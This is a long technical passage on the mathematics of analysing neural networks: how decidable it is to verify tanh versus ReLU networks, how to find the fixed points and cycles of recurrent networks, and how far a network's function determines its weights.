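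For one half of the proof, suppose we can decide statements with exponentials. To decide a statement about a network, we replace every sigmoid y = σ(x) with the condition (eˣ + 1) y = eˣ, treat tanh and the logarithmic ReLU similarly, and decide the resulting statement.

For the other half, suppose a perfect verifier exists. It has to answer any question about addition, multiplication and exponentials, although a network has no obvious way to multiply two of its inputs. Isac and colleagues build what is missing in four steps:

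1. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that it is enough to decide statements that use e^(1/(1+x²)) in place of eˣ, and that a computer can turn any such statement into a "there is" question. Verification asks a question of the same kind, namely whether there is an input that violates the property.
2. Logarithms come next. For x ≥ 1, the logarithmic ReLU of x − 1 is ln x. For x between 0 and 1, let s be the number whose sigmoid is x and t the number whose tanh is x. Then ln x = s − 2t + ln(x + 1), because the unwanted logarithms cancel. With x = ½, this gives 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, as it should. The verifier can search for s and t as extra inputs.
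3. Logarithms make multiplication possible, since for positive numbers c = ab exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. Negative numbers and zero are separate cases.
4. Finally, y = e^(1/(1+x²)) exactly when ln y × (x² + 1) = 1.

The second half of the proof depends on the logarithmic ReLU, which is rare in practice. The sigmoid could be left out, because it is a shifted and rescaled tanh. For networks with tanh alone, the proof shows only that they can be verified if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. If the answer is no, a procedure for tanh networks might still exist. The proof therefore doesn't establish that verifying tanh networks is equivalent to answering Tarski's question, though nobody knows of an exact procedure for deep tanh networks. Isac and colleagues planned to look for a proof that avoids the logarithmic ReLU.

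### Cases that can be decided

For some tanh networks an exact procedure does exist. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, prove this for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, and note that similar results hold for tanh. The idea is to change variables so that the exponentials disappear. In the case of h, the tanh version of the three-unit network, put p = e^(2x₁) and q = e^(2x₂). Then

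h = (p − 1)/(p + 1) + (q − 1)/(q + 1) − 2(pq − e²)/(pq + e²)

Apart from the constant e², this is a ratio of polynomials in p and q, and Tarski's procedure can handle such ratios. A second layer would apply the exponential to the whole fraction, and no such substitution would remove that exponential.

The theorem requires rational weights, and e to the power of each bias and each rescaled input limit must also be rational. But e to a rational power other than zero is never rational, so the theorem does not cover a network with a bias of −1, such as h.

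*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), an unrelated paper on decision-making under uncertainty, uses a technique that appears to remove this restriction. If all the numbers in the problem are rational, the constants are powers of a single number such as e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator. We can treat that number as an unknown z and use Tarski's procedure to eliminate every other variable, which leaves conditions on the signs of polynomials in z with integer coefficients. Since e is transcendental, any of these polynomials with a nonzero coefficient is nonzero at the true value of z, so we can find its sign by computing it to enough decimal places.

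Depth is also no obstacle if the network has only one tanh unit. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti describe a procedure, available in the program Redlog, for statements in which the exponential function appears once. A safety property of a ReLU network with a single tanh unit can be written in this form, whatever the network's size or the unit's position.

### Where Tarski's question stands

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The real-number version of the conjecture concerns n real numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others. Under the conjecture, at least n of these numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates them. Applied to 1 and e, the conjecture implies that no such equation relates e and eᵉ.

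A decision procedure has difficulty recognising when an expression with exponentials is exactly zero. A computer can calculate the expression to as many decimal places as we like, and if the value is not zero, enough digits will show this. If all the digits so far are zeros, however, a later one might not be. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti explain that it would help to have a way to compute, for each expression of the relevant kind, a whole number t such that the value is either exactly zero or larger than 1/t in size. The computer could then stop after finitely many digits. Such a t always exists, and Schanuel's conjecture implies that it can be computed.

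Whether the theory of the real exponential field is decidable still seems to be an open question. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof of decidability, but it too assumes Schanuel's conjecture. They also recall that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so any proof of decidability would also prove that weaker form. Van Vliet's *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) called the problem unsolved, and *Reward Objectives* (October 2026) described decidability as known only under Schanuel's conjecture.

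Tarski's question and Schanuel's conjecture both still seemed to be open in November 2026. AI systems settled so many famous problems that autumn that even a statement from September could be out of date. Pila (2026), in the November survey *On the work of Jacob Tsimerman*, states Tarski's question without an answer, and the survey is recent enough to mention OpenAI's result that no algorithm can decide whether polynomial equations have rational solutions. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026), also from November, still treats Schanuel's statement as a conjecture.

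Even so, a tanh classifier changes its answer only finitely many times along any straight line through the input space, just as a ReLU classifier does. This follows from Wilkie's proof that any set of real numbers that can be described with addition, multiplication, inequalities and the exponential is a finite collection of points and intervals. This fails if the sine replaces the exponential. The zeros of the sine can be used to define the whole numbers, and Pila notes that the resulting theory is undecidable. For tanh, the finite description exists, but there may be no procedure that computes it.

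### Accepting a small error

Exact questions of this sort can turn on an arbitrarily small difference, which an engineer may not care about. Suppose we settle for an answer that may be wrong when the network is within some small distance ε of violating the property. For ACAS Xu, we can combine the four conditions for a violation into one number, using a construction from Isac and colleagues:

v = −ReLU(y₀ − y₁) − ReLU(y₀ − y₂) − ReLU(y₀ − y₃) − ReLU(y₀ − y₄)

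The value v is zero if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and negative otherwise. Adding four ReLUs therefore turns the safety property into a question about how high a single output can go, a problem known in the literature as reachability. The exact question is whether v ever reaches 0, and the tolerant question is whether it ever reaches −ε.

With this tolerance, the difference in decidability disappears. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that tolerant reachability is NP-complete for any activation function with limited slope, smooth or piecewise linear, including ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh.

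A grid shows why tolerance makes such a difference. Does h ever exceed 1.7 on the unit square? On that square, h changes at a rate of at most 1.58 in either input. If we evaluate it on a grid of 11 by 11 points, every input lies within 0.05 of a grid point in each direction, so h can be at most 0.158 higher there. The largest value on the grid is below 1.54, so h stays below 1.7. Had the threshold been the exact maximum, about 1.533, no grid would have been fine enough. (Grids are also hopeless with many inputs, which is where the NP-hardness comes from.)

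Ivanov and colleagues use a related notion, δ-decidability, which loosens every condition of the problem by a small amount δ. They show that verifying sigmoid networks of any depth is decidable in this sense. Isac and colleagues point out that allowing an error at each unit isn't the same as allowing one at the output, and they leave the connection between the two for later work.

For safety, an approximate answer is almost as useful as an exact one. If a collision-avoidance network comes within one part in a billion of giving the wrong advice, its designers should want to retrain it whether or not the property holds. The theorems are also about ideal networks that compute with real numbers. A network on a computer rounds its numbers and has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle checking them all would verify it, whatever its activation function. In practice there are too many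 to check, since five 32-bit inputs allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Rounding does not make ReLU networks easier to verify either. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying networks with low-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of bits, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete.

### Straight lines around curves

Current verifiers mostly enclose each activation function between two straight lines that are valid over the range of sums the unit can receive, instead of using grids or exact case splits. They pass the bounds on each layer to the next, which places the output between two affine functions of the input, whose extremes are easy to find.

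For the third unit of f, the sum s = x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1. In that range ReLU(s) is never below s/2. The other two units simply pass on x₁ and x₂, so

f ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 2 × s/2 = 1

This short calculation proves what previously took two linear programs, but the bound depends on the slope of the line. The lines 0 and s also lie below ReLU(s), and using either one would have proved only that f ≤ 2. Verifiers therefore search for good slopes, and split a unit into its on and off cases only when the best lines still give too loose a bound.

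The same method works for tanh with slightly more care. Between 0 and 1, tanh curves downwards, so it lies below each of its tangents. If we bound the first two units from above by the tangent at ½, and the third from below by a line of slope 0.42 through (−1, tanh(−1)), we get h ≤ 1.67 on the whole square, which is enough to answer the question about 1.7 without a grid. If we split the third unit at s = 0 and choose the lines again, the bound drops below 1.54. The true maximum is about 1.533.

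The difference between piecewise-linear and smooth networks is smaller here. Once a ReLU is split, each piece is a straight line, so after at most one split per unit nothing is left to approximate and the search must end. A tanh curve stays curved on every interval, so each further split improves the bound without making it exact. The search still finishes if the property holds with some margin, but it may run forever if there is none. In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for smooth networks.

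The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on shared problems every year. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised lines with splitting and runs on graphics processors, won every edition from 2021 to 2025. ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks, but leading programs now solve nearly all of its problems within the time limit of about two minutes each.

The competition's benchmarks have also included much larger ReLU networks than transformers. The ReLU image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million weights, though its benchmark allowed only very small changes to the image. The vision transformers have fewer than 100,000 weights. Their smooth functions are only part of the reason for this gap. Transformers also multiply computed quantities together, and a verifier must bound those products too, so the bounds loosen quickly from layer to layer. This kind of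 proof is far out of reach for large language models, which have billions of weights.

A guarantee can also be too narrow to be useful. The ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice, but safety depends on whether the aircraft stay apart after a whole series of turns, each of which changes the network's next inputs. Ivanov and colleagues chose sigmoid networks to verify closed loops of this kind. For a fixed x, the function y(t) = σ(tx) satisfies the differential equation y′ = x y (1 − y), with y(0) = ½ and y(1) = σ(x). They could therefore rewrite the network as a system of differential equations and combine it with the vehicle's equations of motion, which are usually smooth but not linear. Existing tools then computed bounds on all possible behaviour of the combined system. With this method they proved that one network would drive an underpowered car up a hill and that another would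 steer a quadrotor to its goal without hitting an obstacle.

They also compared their method, which uses differential equations, with one that replaced each sigmoid by straight pieces and passed the result to a standard optimiser. At similar precision, the straight-piece method was faster for small networks and for those with few layers. But its running time grew exponentially with depth, while that of the differential-equation method grew linearly.

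## Finding the fixed points and cycles of a recurrent network

A recurrent network feeds its state back in as part of its next input, so a guarantee about a single step covers little of its behaviour. People who use such networks, for example to model recorded neurons or the weather, mainly want to know where the state ends up after many steps. It may settle at a fixed point, a state that the network maps to itself, or repeat a cycle of several states. It may also be chaotic, never repeating, with tiny differences between starting states growing quickly.

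A fixed point or cycle is stable if nearby states move towards it. A stable fixed point can store a memory, and a stable cycle can maintain a rhythm. Unstable ones often lie on the border between states that lead to different outcomes. A list of the fixed points and cycles, with their stability, therefore summarises the network's behaviour in a form that a person may be able to understand. If the activation functions are piecewise linear, we can find these fixed points and cycles by solving linear equations.

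### One unit, by hand

Take a network with one unit, whose state z becomes z′ at the next step:

z′ = 0.5z − 2 ReLU(z) + 1

If z is positive, the update is z′ = −1.5z + 1. Setting z′ = z gives z = 0.4, which is positive, as assumed, so it is a fixed point. It is unstable because the slope there is −1.5, so a state 0.01 above 0.4 moves to 0.015 below it, then 0.0225 above it, and so on.

If z is zero or negative, the formula is z′ = 0.5z + 1, and setting z′ = z gives z = 2. That formula does not apply at 2, so we reject this solution, which is known as a virtual fixed point.

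For a cycle of two steps, suppose the state alternates between a positive value a and a negative value b. Then b = −1.5a + 1 and a = 0.5b + 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a = −0.75a + 1.5, so a = 6/7, about 0.857, and b = −2/7, about −0.286. Both have the signs we assumed, so the cycle exists. The slopes multiply to −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75, so a small deviation shrinks by a quarter each time round the cycle, and the cycle is stable.

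Starting at 0.5, the network passes through 0.25, 0.625, 0.063, 0.906, −0.359, 0.820 and −0.230 as it converges to the cycle. Every other starting state converges to it too, unless it lands exactly on 0.4, as −1.2 does. So the network has no other cycles, and we can work out its long-term behaviour completely with a few lines of arithmetic.

### The same calculation with many units

The usual piecewise-linear recurrent network has the form

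z′ = Az + W ReLU(z) + h

where z is now a list of M numbers, A is a diagonal matrix through which each unit acts on itself, W contains the links between units and h is a constant vector. Brenner, Hess and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, chose this form because its fixed points and cycles can be computed exactly. For a given activation pattern, let D be the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes (1 for on, 0 for off). Then z′ = (A + WD)z + h, and the only candidate for a fixed point in that region is

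z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h

provided the inverse exists. The candidate is real if its signs match D. It is stable if every eigenvalue of A + WD, roughly the factors by which the matrix stretches space in its special directions, is smaller than 1 in size.

For a cycle through two regions with matrices F₁ and F₂, the cycle's point in the first region is (I − F₂F₁)⁻¹(F₂ + I)h. With F₁ = −1.5, F₂ = 0.5 and h = 1, this gives 1.5/1.75 = 6/7 again. Longer cycles involve products of more matrices, but the equations are still linear.

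There can be too many equations to solve. Each of the M units switches where its own coordinate is zero, so all 2^M patterns occur. A cycle of k steps could therefore pass through any of about 2^(Mk) sequences of regions, each with its own equation. For 20 units and ten steps, that is 2^200 sequences.

### Searching a tanh network

No such formula exists for tanh, because the equation for a fixed point contains both z and exponentials of z. The standard method is a numerical search, which Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced for networks that run in continuous time. If F(x) is the rate at which the state x changes, they define

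q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

The function q is zero exactly at the fixed points. An optimiser minimises q from many starting states, usually ones the network visits while doing its task. Running the network forwards would find only stable fixed points. Minimising q also finds saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others.

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a three-bit flip-flop. The network receives brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three inputs, and each output has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. They trained a network of 1,000 tanh units on this task, ran the search from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. Small pushes in opposite directions along it sent the network to different memories.

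They then varied the strength of a pulse that would normally flip one bit. As they raised it, the state came closer and closer to a saddle, until the network finally switched to the other memory. The saddle marks the point at which the bit flips. Nobody had designed this mechanism, and it would be hard to guess from a million weights. (The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.)

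The method also worked where the network never came near a fixed point. A 200-unit network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies had a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, and the linear approximation at that point predicted the frequency well.

Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. It had only two fixed points, but the search also found a sheet of states where q was tiny and the network almost stood still. The network's position on this sheet stored the values of the two pulses for as long as the task required, so an exact list of fixed points would have missed the mechanism.

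The numerical search has taught researchers a good deal about smooth networks, but they can't tell whether it has found every fixed point. A 601st start might have led to a 27th fixed point. The search also misses cycles, because the state keeps moving along a cycle and q stays well above zero.

The results can also be hard to use. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out that it is often unclear which fixed point to linearise around, and that the errors of the linear approximation accumulate from step to step. A piecewise-linear network avoids both problems.

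### Searching fewer regions

*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCYFI, a program that avoids checking most of the 2^(Mk) combinations. It picks regions at random and solves their linear equations. If the signs of the solution put it in different regions, SCYFI switches to those regions and tries again. In the one-unit example, a search that starts on the negative side gets 2, which is positive, so it moves to the positive side and finds 0.4.

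This works much better than one might expect. In networks with two units, the number of combinations SCYFI tried before it found a cycle grew only linearly with the cycle's length. In larger networks with one fixed point planted in a known place, the effort usually grew no faster than polynomially with the number of units. However, Eisenmann and colleagues could prove strong results about its speed only under special conditions on the weights. Each fixed point or cycle that SCYFI returns is exact, but when it stops after a set number of tries, it may have missed others, just as minimising q can.

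SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 steps in a network trained on the electrical activity of a rodent's cortical neuron. The cycle corresponds to the neuron's repeated firing. The network has six state variables, 20 ReLUs and 272 parameters. The SCYFI paper gives its number of regions as 2²⁰, about a million, but 20 hyperplanes cut six-dimensional space into at most 60,460.

Exact solutions also helped Eisenmann and colleagues explain why training sometimes goes wrong suddenly. In one dimension, the fixed point of z′ = sz + h is h/(1 − s), so it goes to infinity as training moves the slope s towards 1. They prove that when a stable fixed point or cycle disappears in this way, the gradient used in training becomes infinite. The neuron model went through such a change during training. It had imitated the neuron quite well shortly before, but then its state diverged.

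Some networks have few enough linear regions that all of them can be searched. In *low-rank* networks, the matrix of connections between N units is the product of an N-by-R matrix and an R-by-N matrix, with R much smaller than N. The units then affect each other only through R numbers, and the state stays in an R-dimensional space. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, note that each ReLU switches on or off along a hyperplane in that space. The formula for one-layer networks therefore limits the number of regions, with the rank R in place of the number of inputs.

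For a network of N units with fixed rank R, the number of linear systems to solve grows like N^R instead of 2^N. A network with 1,000 units and rank 2 needs at most 500,501 systems of two equations each, which a laptop can solve quickly. Solving them all is guaranteed to find every fixed point. With rank 10 the maximum is above 10²³, so the rank has to be low.

Pals and colleagues took a rank-2 network that stored an angle after a brief input, fitted a second network to noisy recordings of it, and solved for all of the second network's fixed points. The second network had recovered the approximate ring of states in which the first stored the angle.

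### Keeping most of the units linear

A more direct remedy is to use fewer ReLUs. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024) describes networks in which only P of the M units have a ReLU and the rest are linear. Such a network has 2^P regions, however many linear units it has. The linear units give the state enough dimensions to keep different trajectories apart.

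These networks were trained on data from chaotic systems, the best known of which is the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of air convection. Accuracy improved with the first few ReLUs and then levelled off, and adding linear units could not make up for too few ReLUs. For the Lorenz system and the similar Rössler system, the networks recovered the smallest piecewise-linear descriptions mathematicians already knew.

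With so few regions, we can give each one a symbol and write a trajectory as a string. In the one-unit example, with + for positive and − for negative, the run from 0.5 is + + + + + − + − + − and so on. Brenner and colleagues prove that such a string ends in one repeated symbol exactly when the state approaches a fixed point, ends in a repeating block exactly when the state approaches a cycle of the same length as the block, and never settles into repetition exactly when the trajectory is irregular. The proof assumes that the state does not diverge and that no eigenvalue has magnitude 1. It also depends on the pieces being linear, because a linear map cannot produce chaos or an isolated cycle within one region.

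Brenner and Koppe (2026) used the same networks in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* to find out where various tasks need a non-linearity. Operations such as gating, where one signal controls whether another gets through, appeared in mostly linear networks.

*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) gives a lower limit on the number of ReLUs a network needs to have a given number of fixed points. Apart from exceptional cases, each region's linear equations have one solution, so a network with Q fixed points needs at least Q regions and therefore at least log₂ Q ReLUs. The Lorenz system has three fixed points, so a network that reproduces them needs at least two ReLUs.

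Training a network that small often fails, even when suitable weights exist. Tamura and Tanaka therefore first trained networks with ten ReLUs, then made some units linear, which merges regions. They never merged two regions that each contained a fixed point. They then retrained the reduced network to imitate the larger one. The table shows how often this gave a minimal model. In the chaotic Chua and Dadras systems, trajectories wind around several centres. For the flip-flops, the second column counts the fixed points of an ideal solution.

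| Task | Fixed points | Success when trained directly | Success when reduced and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Flip-flop, 2 bits | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| Flip-flop, 3 bits | 27 | 29% | 78% |

The networks for the three-bit flip-flop had six ReLUs, and so at most 64 regions. Sussillo and Barak used 1,000 tanh units for this task, though they were not trying to keep the network small.

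A small model can still describe a system incorrectly. For the Dadras system, only 22% of the fixed points were in the right place after retraining, and some of them were already in the wrong place in the networks with ten ReLUs. In the three-bit flip-flop, the successful models had all eight memories in the right place, but only about 41% of the saddles. Someone who inferred the switching mechanism from such a model would get parts of it wrong.

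A network also has to be very small before a person can follow it. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center, includes recurrent ReLU networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with two units and 10 parameters, the researchers went through the linear pieces one by one and derived its error rate, about 1 in 13,000, from the weights. By exploiting symmetries, they more or less understood one with 32 parameters. They did not manage to understand one with 16 units and 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers. They worked out roughly what five of its units compute, such as the largest number so far, but most of the others were too densely connected to interpret.

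ARC wants an explanation that predicts the network's accuracy from its weights, which is a high standard. Exact linear pieces were not enough to meet it for the 432-parameter network, in which every unit is a ReLU and the number of regions grows at each step.

### Borders and continuous time

To predict which outcome a starting state leads to, we need to know not only the fixed points and cycles but also the borders between the sets of states that lead to different outcomes. A border usually consists of the states that flow into a saddle. This set is called the saddle's stable manifold. In the flip-flop, knowing the border would let us work out how strong a pulse has to be to flip a bit from any given state.

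This border is flat within the saddle's own region, where eigenvectors of the region's matrix span it, but it can bend where it enters another region. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) sample points on the flat part, run the network backwards to carry them into neighbouring regions, fit a new piece of the border there and repeat. Running the network forwards instead gives the unstable manifold, the set of states that flow out of the saddle. If the two manifolds cross away from the saddle, the network is chaotic, so the method can establish chaos without relying on how irregular a simulation looks.

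Earlier methods worked only up to about five dimensions. The new one works in more, but it is less exact because its samples can miss a region and it fits the curved pieces numerically. It also requires that no two states have the same successor. The one-unit example would not meet this requirement, because 0.4 and −1.2 both lead to 0.4.

*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) also extends the approach to continuous time, which suits physical systems and irregularly spaced data better. In this version, Az + W ReLU(z) + h is the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. The candidate fixed point in each region becomes −(A + WD)⁻¹h, and SCYFI can search for these candidates as before.

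Cycles are harder to find than fixed points because the network moves between regions. Within a region, the state is a sum of exponentials in time, and there is generally no formula for when such a sum crosses zero and a unit switches. To find a cycle, Brändle and colleagues guess the order in which it visits the regions, write down equations for the starting point and the time spent in each region, and solve them numerically. Exponentials therefore generally prevent exact answers here, as they do for tanh networks, but they come from how the state changes over time, since every unit is piecewise linear.

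In practice the numerical solutions seem to be good enough. A network with 25 state variables and only two ReLUs reproduced a simple model of a firing neuron, and its region boundaries lined up with the moments when the neuron fired. A network with just six ReLUs, fitted to recordings from a real cortical neuron, had both a stable fixed point and a cycle that corresponds to firing. It can therefore keep firing or stay at rest, depending on where it starts, as real cortical neurons often can.

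### Would a few tanh units do as well?

Much of this success may come from having few non-linear units rather than from their being piecewise linear. In the one-unit example, we can replace the ReLU with tanh:

z′ = 0.5z − 2 tanh(z) + 1

A fixed point satisfies 0.5z + 2 tanh(z) = 1. The left side increases with z, so there is exactly one solution, found numerically to be about 0.418. The network's update has a slope of about −1.19 there, so the fixed point is unstable. There is also a cycle between about 1.063 and −0.042, and it is stable because the slopes at those two points multiply to 0.39. This is the same behaviour as with the ReLU, and it is just as easy to understand.

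In an almost-linear network with P tanh units, we can normally eliminate the linear units by algebra, which leaves P equations in P unknowns. If P is 2, the fixed points are where two curves in a plane cross. A computer can enclose all of them within a chosen area by working with intervals instead of single numbers, as long as the curves don't merely touch. The computation needed grows exponentially with P, but so does the number of regions in the ReLU version.

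Low rank also makes a network easier to analyse, whatever its activation function, because one can draw the motion of a rank-2 network on paper even if its units are tanh. But tanh and ReLU networks with the same number of units may not be equally accurate. *Efficient Training of Minimal and Maximal Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) treats a network's units as a set of curves for approximating a differential equation. Under this approach, the choice between tanh and ReLU affects which equations the network can represent.

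ReLU keeps a clearer advantage for cycles. Each sequence of regions gives one linear problem, whereas finding a k-step cycle in the tanh network means solving nonlinear equations for all k states at once. We can still record the signs of the tanh units as a string of letters, but a constant string no longer implies a fixed point, because the network can go through a cycle without any unit changing sign. To find out how much these advantages matter, researchers could train almost-linear networks with two to six tanh units on the same neurons and chaotic systems, and compare what people can work out from each kind of network.

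For some systems, polynomials are better than either. The Lorenz system is three short equations with terms such as xy, and its fixed points take a few lines to find by hand. Brändle and colleagues' comparison included SINDy, a method that builds equations from a library of ready-made terms. SINDy reproduced the Lorenz system best, because its library contained the right terms, but it failed on the neuron recordings. Brenner and colleagues also point out, in their work on almost-linear networks, that people can't necessarily analyse an equation just because they can read it. Although the Lorenz equations are short, mathematicians still use piecewise-linear versions of such systems to study their chaos.

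## Working out the weights from the function, where tanh has the advantage

People often explain a network through its weights. They might point out, for example, that one unit switches on when a temperature passes 3 degrees. But for every number a,

ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(a − x) + a = x

so two ReLU units can compute the function x with a switch at 3, at −5 or anywhere else. The switch belongs to the weights, while the function itself has no threshold. An explanation in terms of weights is about the function only if no essentially different weights give the same function. Mathematicians call such weights identifiable.

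Some explanations don't depend on which weights produce the function. The coefficients from OpenBox, for example, are slopes of the function itself. Activation patterns do depend on the weights, as do the codes that Black and colleagues clustered.

### One hidden layer of tanh units

The function never determines the weights uniquely. Reordering the units in a layer leaves the function unchanged, and because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so does reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. Three units have 6 possible orders and 8 possible choices of sign, so there are 48 ways to write h, the tanh version of the three-unit network.

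Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that networks with one hidden layer of tanh units have no other ambiguity, provided no unit is superfluous. A unit is superfluous if its outgoing weights are all zero, if its weighted sum is constant, or if another unit has the same sum up to sign.

To see why, suppose that two such networks with one input compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a sum of multiples of curves tanh(ax + b), plus a constant, that is zero everywhere. We can take each a to be positive, since flipping the signs of a, b and the multiple together leaves the term unchanged. We need to show that curves with different pairs (a, b) are linearly independent, meaning that the sum can be zero everywhere only if every multiple is zero.

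Tanh is finite at every real number but goes to infinity at certain complex numbers, called poles. Its poles nearest the real line are ±πi/2, so those of tanh(ax + b) are −b/a ± πi/(2a). The sum is zero at every real input, so by the identity theorem it must also be zero at complex inputs. A curve with the largest a has its first pole above the real line at height π/(2a). Curves with a smaller a have their first poles higher up, and curves with the same a but a different b have theirs further left or right. No other curve has a pole at the same point to cancel the infinity, so the curve's multiple must be zero. We can then remove that curve and repeat the argument until none are left. With several inputs, the same argument works along almost any straight line.

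We can also work out the weights from the poles. If x₂ = 0, for instance, h becomes tanh(x₁) − 2 tanh(x₁ − 1). Its poles form two columns, one above and below 0 and the other above and below 1. The positions and spacing of the poles give the incoming weights and biases, and how fast the function grows near them gives the multiples 1 and −2.

### Deeper tanh networks

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the result to any number of layers. His theorem requires every weight to be nonzero, and the biases within a layer to be nonzero and have different absolute values. The ratio of the weights from one unit to any two units in the next layer also must not equal a fraction with a small denominator. Random weights almost always meet these conditions.

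Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the proof for a network with one input t. Each first-layer unit has a column of evenly spaced poles. If a first-layer unit feeds a second-layer unit with weight w, then near a pole t₀ of the first unit, the second unit's input sum is roughly a known multiple of w/(t − t₀). As t approaches t₀, this sum grows without limit and passes through infinitely many values at which tanh is infinite, so the second unit has infinitely many poles crowded around t₀. At these poles 1/(t − t₀) takes almost evenly spaced values, and the spacing gives w up to sign. The poles of a third-layer unit crowd around the second-layer poles in the same way.

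To recover the network, we start with all the points where the output is singular, keep only the ones that others crowd around, and repeat. The number of rounds until no points are left is the number of tanh layers. The last points to disappear are the evenly spaced columns, which give the first layer's weights, and the crowding then gives each later layer in turn. The condition on ratios lets us tell the columns apart. Without it, a column of poles at the odd numbers and another at the even numbers could look like a single column at all the whole numbers.

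Vlačić and Bölcskei's *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) replaced Fefferman's technical conditions and settled how far the function determines the weights in tanh networks of any architecture. According to the summary in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), apart from reordering neurons, different weights give the same function only because of the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t).

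These theorems assume perfect knowledge of the function, but networks with different weights often compute nearly the same function. Between −1 and 1, the functions 100 tanh(0.01x) and 50 tanh(0.02x) differ by at most about 0.0001, although their weights differ by a factor of two. Their nearest poles are at heights of about 157 and 79 in the complex plane, far from any input an analyst could try. A tanh network's weights can therefore be unique in theory even though quite different weights fit its measured outputs almost equally well.

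### What a ReLU function leaves open

Unlike a tanh unit, a ReLU unit can be rescaled by any positive factor without changing the network's function. Since ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. In the three-unit network f, for example, the term −2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is the same as −ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2). Ranking the units by their outgoing weights gives a different ranking for each version. We can easily fix this by rescaling every unit so that its incoming weight vector has length 1.

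A ReLU unit can also sometimes face the other way, because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. Reversing a group of units leaves the function unchanged if the leftover linear terms add up to a constant, which the output bias can absorb. In f they never do. But if the output weight −2 were −1, we could reverse all three units:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 1

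At (−1, −1), all three units on the left are off and all three on the right are on. With one hidden layer, such coincidences happen only for exceptional weights. The identity at the start of this section also needs exceptional weights, with two units switching at the same point. Ramakrishnan's *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) covers all the cases. For typical weights, one-layer ReLU networks are identifiable up to reordering and scaling.

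With two hidden layers, the ambiguity can survive small changes to the weights. For every s up to 1,

ReLU(ReLU(x − s) − (1 − s)) = ReLU(x − 1)

The inner unit switches at s, but the outer unit is off there, so the switch doesn't affect the output. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe other ways this happens. A unit may never switch on, so small changes to its weights make no difference. Two linked units may never be on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.

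A unit that is always on causes a different problem. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit in the next layer with positive weights and a positive bias never switches off and is therefore linear. Suppose two such units compute 2a + b and a + 2b from two first-layer outputs a and b. Units that compute 3a + b and a + b could replace them without changing the network's function, because the next layer can use different weights to get the same sums from either pair.

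A function can leave a ReLU network's weights undetermined even when the network has no more units than it needs. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses pairs of always-on units to build networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, although no unit can be removed without changing it. The construction works for most architectures with at least two hidden layers and several outputs.

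### Reconstructing a network from its bends

Where the kinks do show, they make the units much easier to find than poles at complex inputs. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this to recover the weights of networks by looking only at their outputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the output at many points along long straight lines, and search for the places where the slope jumps.
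2. Fit a flat boundary around each of these places.
3. Check whether the boundary continues straight far away. If it does, it belongs to a first-layer unit, and its equation gives the unit's weights and bias, apart from their scale and which side is on.
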